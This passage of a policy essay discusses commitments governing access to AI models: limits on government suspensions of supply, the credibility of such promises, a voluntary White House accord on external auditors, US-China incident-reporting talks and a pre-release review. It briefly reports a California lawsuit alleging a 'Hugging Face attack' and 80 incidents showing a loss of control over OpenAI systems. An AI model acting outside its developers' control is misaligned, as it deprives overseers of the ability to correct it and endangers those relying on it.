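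A government could evade this limit by issuing a new order on the fifteenth day, so the clause should forbid a second suspension for the same reason. It could also refuse to renew a customer's approval instead of suspending access. The clause should cover newly released models, even though their risks are least understood. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days in June, so a clause that excluded new models would have been useless.

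A promise by one president would also bind the next one only loosely. Legislation or a treaty would be stronger, though Congress changed the terms of nuclear supply in 1978 after customers had signed. The payment therefore matters because, in Patell and Guest's terms, it ties the government's hands without depending on reputation. But the cost of moving some hospitals to another supplier is tiny compared with a serious security threat, so it would deter a careless order much better than a determined one.

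The United States would also have to make concessions. It would have to share intelligence with partners within two days, and after two weeks it would need their agreement to withhold a model from their approved customers. Washington might accept these terms for a handful of close allies, but it seems very unlikely to accept them for fifty countries.

### What governments had adopted by December 2026

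Governments had adopted much less than these proposals would require. In late September 2026, President Trump presented the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which leading AI companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord addresses doubts about self-use, and OpenAI cited it when announcing its four assessors. But it is voluntary, and CNBC notes that it left open who would pay the evaluators, what access they would have and whom they would report to. A signatory could satisfy its wording with a fairly narrow audit.

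A court can demand documents that an invited evaluator can only ask for. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. OpenAI may eventually have to hand over such documents.

The United States and China agreed in September to hold talks on advanced AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The agreement is relevant to the fear that one state will use AI against the other, and to the danger that either will mistake an accident for an attack. Patell and Guest would expect assurances exchanged in such talks to do little by themselves to convince the other side, since a state gives up nothing by making them. But they see regular talks as useful for negotiating commitments that require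 more sacrifice, and for finding out whether the other side believes the commitments already made.

The voluntary pre-release review under the executive order of 2 June is the closest thing to a repeatable release process. It mainly addresses Washington's doubts about whether a company can keep a dangerous capability from spreading. Foreign customers may also benefit if officials find problems before a launch instead of three days after it. But the review covers models that are not yet on sale, so it gives customers no right to notice or consultation if the government later withdraws a model.
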